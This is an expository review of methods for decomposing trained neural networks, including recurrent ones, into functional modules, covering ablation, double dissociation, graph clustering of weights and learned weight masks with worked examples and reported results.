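# Decomposing trained neural networks into functional modules, including recurrent networks

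## What a module is, and how recurrent networks differ from feedforward ones

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple parts, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically from examples. The usual training procedure does not ensure that the weights form parts a person would recognise, so anyone who wants such parts has to look for them in the trained network. People usually hope to find modules. A module is a piece of the network that carries out one function and that someone can study, remove or replace with limited effect on the rest.

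The reasons for decomposing a network are mostly practical. A network is easier to understand in pieces, an engineer might fix one bad behaviour without retraining everything, and a piece that works could be reused in another network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that engineers routinely check, repair and reuse single components of ordinary software, but that these practices do not carry over well to neural networks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, add that reusing a module would benefit the network itself. If it used one multiplier for both a×b and (c+d)×e, that multiplier would learn from the data for both expressions and handle a wider range of numbers in each.

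### Units, weights and layers

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function to produce a single output number:

$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

A layer is a group of units that compute in parallel from the same inputs. In a feedforward network, the signal goes through the layers once, from input to output, and each layer normally has its own weights.

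The activation function *f* makes a unit's response nonlinear. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map. ReLU passes positive sums through and turns negative ones into zero; softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The choice of activation function affects where modules turn up. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on several tasks at once and found that different softplus units tended to serve different tasks, while most tanh units took part in both of the tasks compared.

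Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers E, the network's error on a set of examples: Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. All the examples affect the same weights, so training on one can change the output for another. Bullinaria's 2005 book chapter, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, illustrates this with a network that learns to pronounce English words. Extra training on "dint" improved its pronunciation of "tint". Extra training on "pint", which has an irregular long vowel, made "tint" worse, and extra training on "comb" had little effect on it. This interference makes it hard to edit one behaviour without changing others.

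### Recurrent networks and unrolling

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. That summary is the hidden state, the list of unit outputs that the network carries from one time step to the next. At step *t* the network combines the new input with the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here W holds the weights from the input, and U holds the recurrent weights, from the hidden state back to itself. Written out for three steps, with h₀ usually all zeros, the computation is:

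$$h_1 = f(W x_1 + U h_0 + b)$$
$$h_2 = f(W x_2 + U h_1 + b)$$
$$h_3 = f(W x_3 + U h_2 + b)$$

This rewriting, called unrolling, turns the loop into a feedforward network with one copy of the recurrent layer per time step. The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes the layers of this network as sharing their parameters across time. This use of the same weights in several places, called weight sharing, also occurs in image networks, which apply one filter at every position of a picture.

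Suppose a recurrent network has one ReLU unit, with input weight W = 1, recurrent weight U = 0.5 and no bias. Given the inputs 1, 0, 0, its hidden state is 1, 0.5, 0.25, a fading memory of the first input. Raising U to 0.8 changes the sequence to 1, 0.8, 0.64. The third step can't be changed alone because it has no weight of its own. Each weight in an ordinary feedforward network belongs to one stage of the computation, but a recurrent network reuses its weights at every step, so identifying a weight doesn't tell us when it matters. This causes trouble for several decomposition methods.

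### Gates

Simple recurrent networks lose old information quickly. Two widely used designs add gates, which are units that multiply other signals by a value between 0 and 1 to control how much of each signal passes through.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has a second list of numbers in addition to the hidden state. This list, called the cell state, serves as the network's memory. As *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) explains, a forget gate controls how much of the old memory to discard, an input gate controls how much new information to write, and an output gate controls how the network computes its output from the updated memory.

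The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, makes do with two gates and no separate cell state. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, write its update as

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t$$

where h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new state and zₜ is the update gate. A value of zₜ near 0 keeps the old state and a value near 1 replaces it. A reset gate decides how much of the old state goes into the candidate in the first place. (Conventions differ: in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) a high update gate means copying the old state.) Both gates depend on the current input and the previous hidden state, so a GRU with fixed weights can hold its memory at one step and overwrite it at the next.

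Gates also show why it matters whether one looks for modules among units or among weights. A gating unit has one set of weights from the input and another from the hidden state. One function could open the gate through the first set and a different function through the second. An analysis of units would then find that the two functions overlap, even though they use separate weights. Csordás and colleagues favor looking among weights because, in their view, weights do the computing and units may do little more than carry signals.

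### Three senses of "module"

Researchers use the word in at least three ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the structural sense, a module is a group of units with dense connections inside the group and sparse connections to everything else. In the functional sense, a module is defined by what it does, and the usual test is to remove it, which should impair one function while the others still work. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor for further requirements, including that a module should respond only to certain kinds of input and have restricted access to information outside itself.

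The third sense comes from software engineering, where a module has an interface that fixes its inputs and outputs, and any module that meets the same specification can replace it. Lee and colleagues argue that most methods for splitting networks follow the architecture and don't provide such an interface. A split model can keep the original's accuracy on the test set and still behave differently from it on inputs the test set doesn't cover.

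A part can qualify in one sense and fail in another. Béna and Goodman built a case to order. They took two groups of 25 recurrent units, densely wired internally, and showed each group an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or both even. The task invites a division of labour, because each group could recognise its own digit and send across a single bit, odd or even. The experimenters controlled *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed. A standard score for structural modularity, Q, compares the number of connections inside groups with the number that random wiring would put there, and for this network it comes to

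$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which runs from 0 for full wiring to a ceiling of 0.5 for complete separation. With *p* at 0.1, Q is about 0.41, which counts as very modular. Yet above 0.4 the groups still showed only weak specialisation. Three measures agreed on this: how well a separate classifier could read each digit from each group, how much it hurt to remove a group, and how far a group's activity stayed the same when only the other digit changed. Specialisation rose sharply only near the ceiling. In an earlier version with 100 units per group, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures did not start to rise until Q passed 0.49.

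The groups are therefore structural modules but barely functional ones. Part of the reason is surely bandwidth. At *p* = 0.1 there are about 62 connections in each direction, for a job that needs one bit. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests a more general explanation, that structural modules become functional ones only if the chains of connections from input to output also stay within the module boundaries. In a recurrent network those chains get longer with every time step, and each step adds another point where they can cross a boundary. These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman concede that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But a result this clear, on a task designed to encourage specialisation, is a good reason not to infer function from wiring.

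Functional modularity can also appear before structural modularity. Tomoda and colleagues trained recurrent networks with a penalty on the information shared by two groups of units. The groups' activity separated early in training, while the weights became modular later and only moderately. Because the penalty directly encouraged separate activity, we can infer little from this about ordinary training.

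A component can pass the removal test in its own network and still fail in another because the interfaces don't match. Suppose two of the digit networks have specialised perfectly, and each digit recogniser sends its one bit along a single wire. Training doesn't determine whether a high signal means "odd" or "even", so the two networks may use opposite codes. If they do, and a recogniser is moved from one network into the other, the part that receives its signal will treat every odd digit as even. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, can be necessary for a behaviour, carry readable information about it, and repair the damage when experimenters restore its original activity, yet still fail to steer the model when they move that activity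 into a different prompt. A whole layer has roughly the opposite problem. Its inputs and outputs are well defined, but it usually takes part in so many functions that removing it damages most of them.

### Ablation and double dissociation

Ablation, or lesioning, means removing part of a network, usually by setting its weights or its units' outputs to zero, and measuring what changes. This gives causal evidence that observing the network alone cannot provide.

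Evidence from lesions has known weaknesses. A lesioned network may enter states that never arose in training, so *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats lesion results as a stress test of the model rather than as evidence of what the missing component normally does. The rest of the network can also make up for the loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which later components of language models partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by amounts that varied from input to input. A small effect may therefore mean that the removed part does little or that other parts compensated for its loss.

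In a double dissociation, removing part A harms task 1 but not task 2, and removing part B harms task 2 but not task 1. Both results are needed because the first alone may only mean that task 1 is more fragile. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. Bullinaria describes one patient who read regular and invented words perfectly but only 47% of irregular words, and another who read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers took such pairs of patients as evidence for two separate reading systems in the brain.

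That conclusion can be wrong. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one small feedforward network to form English past tenses, then trained it again under two different handicaps:

| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
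| Regular ending often missing from the training examples | 38% | 97% |

A single system handles both kinds of verb, even though the result looks like a textbook double dissociation. The handicaps acted during training, and one changed only the examples, not the network, so this differs considerably from ablating a trained network. A closer case is a 1995 model by David Plaut, which McClelland and Lupyan also describe. It mapped written words to meanings through both feedforward and recurrent connections. Cutting the feedforward connections impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones, and cutting the recurrent connections had the opposite effect. Concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections because they had more features of meaning, but neither set of connections was a module for one kind of word.

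Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over Plaut's model is largely about terminology, which is partly right, since the two sets of connections are different parts that do different things. Bullinaria's two warnings about method are more useful. In a very small network, a single unit can act as a module by accident. Also, when two tasks use one shared resource in different ways, the task that is more impaired can change as the damage grows, so light and heavy versions of the same lesion can produce an apparent double dissociation. Researchers can check for this second problem in an artificial network by varying the size of each lesion, which neurologists cannot do with patients. If the double dissociation remains, it shows that the two tasks depend on the two parts to different degrees, but showing that either part is dedicated to its task requires further evidence.

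### Responding to something without being needed for it

Selective units respond strongly to one thing, such as faces, and weakly to everything else. Finding them is not a substitute for lesions, because a unit's selectivity doesn't show how removing it would affect the network. Suppose units *a* and *b* both output 1 when a face is present and 0 otherwise, and a later unit reports a face whenever *a* + *b* exceeds 0.5. Both *a* and *b* detect faces perfectly, but removing only one of them doesn't change the report. If both are removed, the later unit can no longer report faces.

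Real networks contain this redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a readable unit in a language model, one that distinguished function words from content words, had a negligible effect on the model's predictions because training had spread the same feature over many units. A unit can also carry information that no later part of the network uses, or its response can arise by chance from how it is wired. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found about 250 face-selective units in one layer of 43,264 units in untrained image networks with random weights.

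Measurements of trained networks support this. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared how selective each unit was for one class of image with how much removing it harmed performance. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) worked out which combinations of kept and zeroed units let a small network answer questions about animals correctly. They distinguish units that a task needs, units that interfere with it, and units that make no difference. A unit's activity correlated with its importance, at 0.661, but many highly active units mattered little.

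Selectivity can still be a clue to function. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) showed that removing some single units substantially hurts accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy, so part of the earlier null result came from averaging over classes. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silencing whole groups of similarly selective units produced distinct and predictable failures of recognition. Removing a group avoids some of the redundancy that hides the role of a single unit, but it can still miss a function that lies along a subspace, a set of directions in the activity that need not line up with individual units. Saha and colleagues found separable functions in such subspaces in their tanh networks.

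## Clustering the connections between units

The most direct way to look for modules is to search the connections between units for structural modules, which are densely connected groups of units, regardless of what the network does. Network scientists already had tools for finding such groups in networks such as friendships, and between 2017 and 2021 several teams tried these tools on trained neural networks.

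### From weights to a graph

A feedforward network can be represented as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each unit is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. Weights of 3 and −3 both become edges of strength 3, because either one gives the first unit a strong effect on the second. The graph leaves out biases. In image networks, each node is usually a channel, which is all the outputs of one filter across the whole image.

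Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden units h₁ and h₂, and outputs y₁ and y₂. The edges x₁–h₁, h₁–y₁ and x₂–h₂ have strength 3, and the edges h₂–y₂, x₁–h₂ and x₂–h₁ have strength 1. The natural split puts x₁, h₁ and y₁ in one group and x₂, h₂ and y₂ in the other, which cuts two edges with a total strength of 2. But snipping off y₂ by itself cuts only 1, so a method that simply minimised the total cut would do that instead. The normalised cut, or n-cut, prevents this by dividing each group's outgoing strength by the group's size:

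$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here W is the total strength of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. The volume, vol, is the sum of the edge strengths at every unit in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. The natural split scores 2/14 + 2/10 ≈ 0.34, the lowest possible for two groups in this graph. Separating y₂ from the other units scores 1/1 + 1/23 ≈ 1.04.

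*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) gives a more intuitive interpretation of the score. If you pick one of the *k* groups at random, then pick an edge end in it with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by *k*. For the natural split, that chance is about 17%.

Finding the best split exactly is impractical for large graphs, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and each unit's total strength on the diagonal of a matrix D, then compute

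$$L = D^{-1}(D - A)$$

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per unit, that L merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to strongly connected units. To get *k* groups, take the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, treat each unit's *k* numbers as coordinates, and group the points that lie close together. In the example, the first eigenvector is the same for every unit and so carries no information. The second does the work:

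| Unit | x₁ | h₁ | y₁ | x₂ | h₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total edge strength | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Second eigenvector | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.02 | −0.82 | −1.00 | −1.43 |

The positive and negative entries are the two groups.

The modularity score Q, which Béna and Goodman used for their two-group networks, rates a split in a different way. In general form,

$$Q=\sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right)$$

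where e_c is the share of all edge strength that lies inside group *c*, and a_c is the share of all edge ends attached to that group. The a_c² term is the share that random wiring would put inside the group. The natural split scores (0.50 − 0.34) + (0.33 − 0.17) ≈ 0.32, against a ceiling of 0.5 for two groups.

Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the graph, and so can change both scores, even though the network still computes exactly the same function. Filan and colleagues standardised this scaling when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because a network could otherwise improve its score without reorganising.

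### Taking a merged network apart

Most methods for finding communities in a network assume that members of a community connect to one another, but units in the same layer of a feedforward network do not. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) therefore groups units by the similarity of their connections. Two hidden units belong together if they receive from the same units in the previous layer and send to the same units in the next. The method discards weak weights and treats the rest as equal. It then alternates between estimating each community's typical connections and reassigning units to the communities that fit them best.

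The main test of the method had a known answer. Three random networks, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden units and 15 outputs, generated data that were merged to train one new network with 45 units per layer. The new network's architecture allowed connections between any of the parts, although a penalty on weight size pushed unneeded weights towards zero. The method split the trained network back into three independent networks.

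Next they made the problem harder by adding links between the three original networks, each joining a whole group of units in one layer to a group in the next. The method still sorted the units almost correctly with up to seven links, but failed with eight or more. This is surprisingly good, since three groups in each of three layers leave only 12 places for a link between different networks. It worked because two groups that share some connections can still have recognisably different connection patterns. The result is limited, however, because although the groups can still be found after seven links, they are no longer independent, and removing one would affect the outputs of others.

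The success also depended on the data having separate parts. Watanabe and colleagues found that, on such data, networks with higher modularity tended to make smaller errors on new examples, with correlations as strong as −0.61. The correlation was −0.03 on real statistics about Japanese municipalities.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Ordinary training data does not come with a known answer, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. They randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement, and tested whether the original had a lower n-cut than the copies. This comparison controls for uneven weights, which make any graph easier to split because a cut can run through the weak edges. They divided each network into 12 groups and made 50 shuffled copies of it. They had pruned most of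 the networks, removing 90% of the weights during the last part of training.

| Pruned network | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with an L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
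| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

(Dropout switches off random units during training. An L1 penalty charges the network for the absolute size of its weights.)

Fully connected networks were reliably more clusterable than chance, except when trained with penalties on the weights, and results for convolutional networks were mixed. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were also more clusterable than nearly all their shuffled copies, though sometimes by tiny margins. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.13 against 4.19 for its shuffled copies, where a lower score means more clusterable.

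The clusters are still poorly separated after training. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of an average cluster's edge strength goes to units outside it, compared with about 86% before training. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

To find out why clusterability appears, Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, training did not change the n-cut. When they cut the set to 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten became more clusterable than their shuffles. The clusters therefore come from learning, not just from running the training algorithm. But random labels contain no meaningful subtasks, so clusters can evidently form even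 when there are no recognisable functions for them to perform. In another test, networks trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines were no more clusterable than networks trained on either alone, although they should have been if clusters specialised in types of input.

Later results have not made ordinary networks look more modular. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found the clusters in pre-trained models highly enmeshed and instead trained networks for clusterability. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, also trained for modularity, using small networks that steer an agent around a grid. They gave each unit a position and penalised long connections. Separate modules emerged for movement along different axes, and they checked each module's role by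 altering weights. Even in these networks, the Louvain algorithm, a popular method that searches for the division with the highest Q, wrongly split modules. It worked better when they initially left out the input units and then merged groups based partly on how their activity correlated.

### Recurrent weight matrices

Recurrent networks are in some ways easier to cluster. Each weight matrix in a feedforward network connects two different layers, so the full graph has to combine several matrices. In a recurrent network, the rows and columns of the recurrent matrix U list the same units, so U is square and is by itself the whole graph of the hidden layer. Units in this layer connect to each other, so the obstacle that Watanabe and colleagues worked around does not arise. The size of the graph also does not depend on the length of the input sequence.

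Converting the recurrent weights into a graph loses some information. Two units can have a different weight in each direction, so Tomoda and colleagues added the two absolute values, |U| + |Uᵀ|. They also deleted each unit's connection to itself, so the one-unit network whose self-connection kept a fading memory of its input would become a graph with no edges. For their GRU, they built the graph from the weights that produce the candidate state and left out the recurrent weights that control the gates.

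A bigger loss is that the graph doesn't record when units are active. Suppose units *a* and *b* each connect to *c* with a weight of 2, but *a* is active only at the first step and *b* at every step. Their edges to *c* are identical in the graph. Graphs of image networks lose information about position in a similar way, since a channel stands for a filter at every position, but the computation in a recurrent network often depends mainly on the order of the steps.

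Béna and Goodman measured how specialised their two groups of recurrent units were at each time step, while the wiring stayed fixed. In densely interconnected networks, specialisation collapsed as soon as the groups began to exchange signals. In another version, the two digits appeared at random moments, and both groups tended to specialise in whichever digit was visible while the other was absent. The same partition of the graph therefore described the division of labour reasonably well at some time steps and poorly at others.

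Tomoda and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of activity and weights in recurrent networks, using networks they had pushed towards modules. They divided 40 recurrent units into two halves before training, then trained the network to remember the positions of two on/off switches. Training also penalised the mutual information between the halves, which is how much the activity of one half reveals about the other. A second network estimated this quantity throughout training.

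All 20 networks learned the task, but only 10 reached a clear structural separation, defined as a Q above 0.1 for the weights, which is a fairly low threshold. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues describe in detail, one half of the network handled both switches, while the other lost most of its connections and produced little but noise. Because noise carries almost no information about anything else, this satisfied the penalty without creating two working modules.

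In the 10 successful runs, the activity of the halves separated within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, before the weights did. Looking only at successful runs could have distorted the timing, but activity also separated before the weights on average across all 20 runs of a second task, in which a GRU separated two mixed chaotic signals. Without the penalty, most units in the memory task responded to both switches.

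The second task also produced the clearest warning against relying on the graph. The networks normally trained with an additional penalty on large weights. When the experimenters removed it, Q for the activity stayed at 0.38, but Q for the weights fell from 0.09 to 0.01. The two halves still behaved differently, and a clustering of the weights would have had almost nothing to find. (Researchers can also cluster recurrent units by their activity across tasks, which avoids this particular problem.)

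### Ablating the clusters

Clustering can suggest that a group of units shares a function, but this has to be tested. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) split clusters from several image classifiers by layer and removed each piece by setting the weights into and out of its units to zero. They compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drops from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer, because removing a large enough group from almost any layer lowers accuracy somewhat.

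Unusually many of the clusters were important, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. On a scale where 1 means as damaging as a random group, clusters based on the weights of the whole network averaged 1.21 in a large ImageNet network but only 0.68 in one trained on CIFAR-10. So the method finds some groups that the network depends on, along with many that matter less than units picked at random.

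Hod and colleagues also tested whether clusters had distinct functions. If a cluster recognised one class of image, removing it should hurt performance on that class much more than on the others. On average, however, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group of units did. They also generated images designed to excite a whole cluster at once. In most of the networks, these images excited the clusters more strongly than similarly generated images excited random groups. This suggests that the units in a cluster often respond to related features, even though those features don't correspond to the classes. Graphs built from correlations in activity gave broadly similar results to graphs built from weights.

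The recommendation to use clustering to screen for groups of units that deserve closer study seems about right. Ablation can then show that the network needs a particular cluster, but a drop in overall accuracy doesn't show what the cluster does, or whether it does only one thing. Finding that out takes separate tests of the functions involved, and the graph doesn't show which functions to test.

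## Finding the weights a function needs by learning a mask

Csordás and colleagues start from a function, such as adding two numbers, rather than from the connections, and search a trained network for the weights that perform it. The result is a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep. Because the search covers individual weights, it can separate two functions that use the same units.

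### Training a mask

The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Each weight wᵢ gets one trainable number lᵢ, called a logit, and the sigmoid σ(lᵢ) gives the probability of keeping that weight. Every weight starts with a high probability, 0.9. At each training step the procedure draws a random on/off value bᵢ for every weight, runs the network with weights wᵢbᵢ on examples of the chosen function only, and adjusts the logits to lower

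$$L = E_{\text{task}}(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term is the network's error on the chosen function. The second is a penalty that pushes every logit down, so a weight tends to stay in the mask only if removing it would raise the error. After training, the weights with a probability above 0.5 form the module.

The values have to be on or off because a mask of fractions could rescale the weights and so build a new function. But an on/off choice gives training nothing to work with, since a tiny change to a logit almost never flips it. Csordás and colleagues therefore compute a soft value first:

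$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(l_i - \ln\frac{\ln U_1}{\ln U_2}\right)$$

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The procedure sets bᵢ to 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5, which happens with probability exactly σ(lᵢ). When it works out how to change the logits, it treats bᵢ as if it had been sᵢ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i} \approx \frac{\partial E_{\text{task}}}{\partial (w_i b_i)}\; w_i\, s_i(1-s_i) + \alpha$$

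Suppose lᵢ is 0 and the random numbers make sᵢ equal to 0.7. The network runs with the weight fully on, but the gradient uses the slope of the soft value, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This approximation is called the straight-through estimator.

If the penalty strength α is too low, modules appear to share more weights than they do, and if it is too high, the mask removes weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until accuracy starts to drop and then lowering it slightly.

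In an LSTM, the same mask applies at every time step, so it cannot show at which step a function needs a weight. The mask is also the same for every input, whereas the causal importance values in some later methods vary with the input and position.

### Two tests and a surprising pair of adders

Csordás and colleagues expect a modular network to use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights wherever a function is repeated (reuse). They measure how much two masks overlap, but they put more trust in how accuracy changes when a mask is applied or inverted. Applying a mask shows whether the module can perform its function alone. Inverting the mask ablates the module, removing its weights and keeping the rest.

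To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected the operation. To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The feedforward network saw one pair at a time. One LSTM saw both pairs together, and another saw the first pair for three steps, then the second for three more.

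All the intact networks scored 100%. Each module alone scored 100% on its own function and at most 3% on the other. Guessing would score about 1%. The table shows accuracy after removing a module. The first and second functions are addition and multiplication in one task, and a + b and c + d in the other.

| Task and network | First module removed: first function | First module removed: second function | Second module removed: first function | Second module removed: second function |
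|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply, feedforward | 13% | 69% | 20% | 17% |
| Add or multiply, LSTM | 2% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Two additions, feedforward | 20% | 94% | 92% | 21% |
| Two additions, LSTM, together | 2% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Two additions, LSTM, in turn | 4% | 96% | 99% | 3% |

These results are nearly the reverse of what a modular design would give. The two additions are the same function, yet they show a clean double dissociation, so the networks had learned two adders. Removing addition or multiplication, however, damages the other, and in the LSTM removing either destroys both. Csordás and colleagues still see some specialisation, because the masks for addition and multiplication overlap less in the hidden layers than at the input and output. That is a fair description of which weights the masks keep, but the two modules can't be removed independently.

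The feedforward network and the LSTM also failed differently when given the wrong mask. The feedforward network performed the operation the mask was trained for, regardless of the instruction. The LSTM's output was usually neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

The LSTM that received the pairs in turn is the most relevant case for recurrent networks. It had the same weights available at steps 1 to 3 and at steps 4 to 6, but it used largely different ones for the two sums. Sharing weights over time evidently does not make a network reuse a function over time. But part of the separation came from the input and output connections. When Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden-layer weights of the second adder, accuracy was 76% on the first sum and 42% on the second.

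To check that the method could detect shared weights, the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's in a feedforward network, so that nothing distinguished the pairs in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. Smaller networks share more weights. In a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, new tasks reused under 20% of the old weights until the network ran out of free ones.

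The proposed explanation is that reusing one adder requires routing that is hard to learn. The network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same format and send each answer to the right place. In an ordinary network, the weights that move data also transform it, so learning a second adder may be easier than learning to deliver data unchanged.

### Commands and images

Reuse matters because a compositional solution, one that builds answers by combining general rules, should apply each rule wherever it is needed. However, Csordás and colleagues point out that a network could keep several copies of a rule and still combine its rules properly.

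They looked for more direct evidence in SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", which a network must turn into "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all commands, so that both networks could do the full task. Then they trained masks on restricted sets of commands. One set contained "jump" only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every kind of combination. If the network applied one general rule for "twice", the mask should keep the weights for that rule, and they should still work for "jump". In both networks, accuracy fell sharply on the combinations left out of the restricted sets. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for JUMP. Similarly, in a transformer trained on mathematics problems, masks trained on easy problems lost accuracy on hard ones that follow the same rules.

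This is good evidence that the networks had weights for particular combinations, but weaker evidence that they had no general rules. The penalty favours the smallest set of weights that fits the restricted examples. If a network contained both a general rule and a shortcut that needed fewer weights, the mask could keep only the shortcut.

The image experiments used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the other nine classes, leaving the output layer unmasked. Accuracy on the excluded class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network with dropout and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. When the mask was trained without "airplane", the small network labelled planes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

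These class-specific weights look like a strong case of specialisation, but there is another possible reason for the drop. With no airplanes in the examples, any change that makes the network less likely to answer "airplane" lowers its error. The mask can therefore gain by suppressing the class as well as by dropping weights that only airplanes need. (Other methods train a mask for each class using inputs near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes.)

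### Subnetworks for parts of a task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pointed out that Csordás and colleagues had never looked for a single subroutine, such as "repeat", inside SCAN. Their own tasks combined two known subroutines. In one, the network picked the odd one out of four images. Three images showed two shapes that were both touching and nested, and the fourth broke one of those conditions. They trained one mask for "inside" and another for "contact", using a similar method that gradually hardens a soft mask instead of drawing random ones. Similar tasks tested counting in images and grammatical agreement in sentences.

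They examined two image networks, ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and a small language model, BERT-Small, none of which is recurrent. In all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own subroutine than on the other one. Removing the subnetwork gave a significant difference in only 8 of the 16. Both subroutines passed the removal test in only two of the eight network-task pairs: ResNet50 on inside-and-number and BERT-Small on matching pronouns to nouns. Pretraining made the language model's subnetworks more reliably modular but had no clear effect on the image networks.

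The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Lepori and colleagues tested whether different subroutines use separable weights, which is specialisation. They did not test whether a network uses the same "inside" detector in two places, so their results do not explain the lack of reuse. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) accurately describes the combined evidence as mixed, but much of that is because the two papers asked different questions.

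In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) come closer to testing reuse. They trained one transformer on ten string-editing operations and learned masks over unit activity instead of weights. The subnetwork for copying a string was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The subnetworks for "repeat" and "swap" could also copy, but the copying subnetwork could not repeat a string, although repeating is just copying twice. Combining the subnetworks for "repeat" and "reverse" produced one that could echo the last symbol with 78% accuracy, which neither could do alone. The operations therefore share some parts, but this overlap does not show that "repeat" uses copying as a step.

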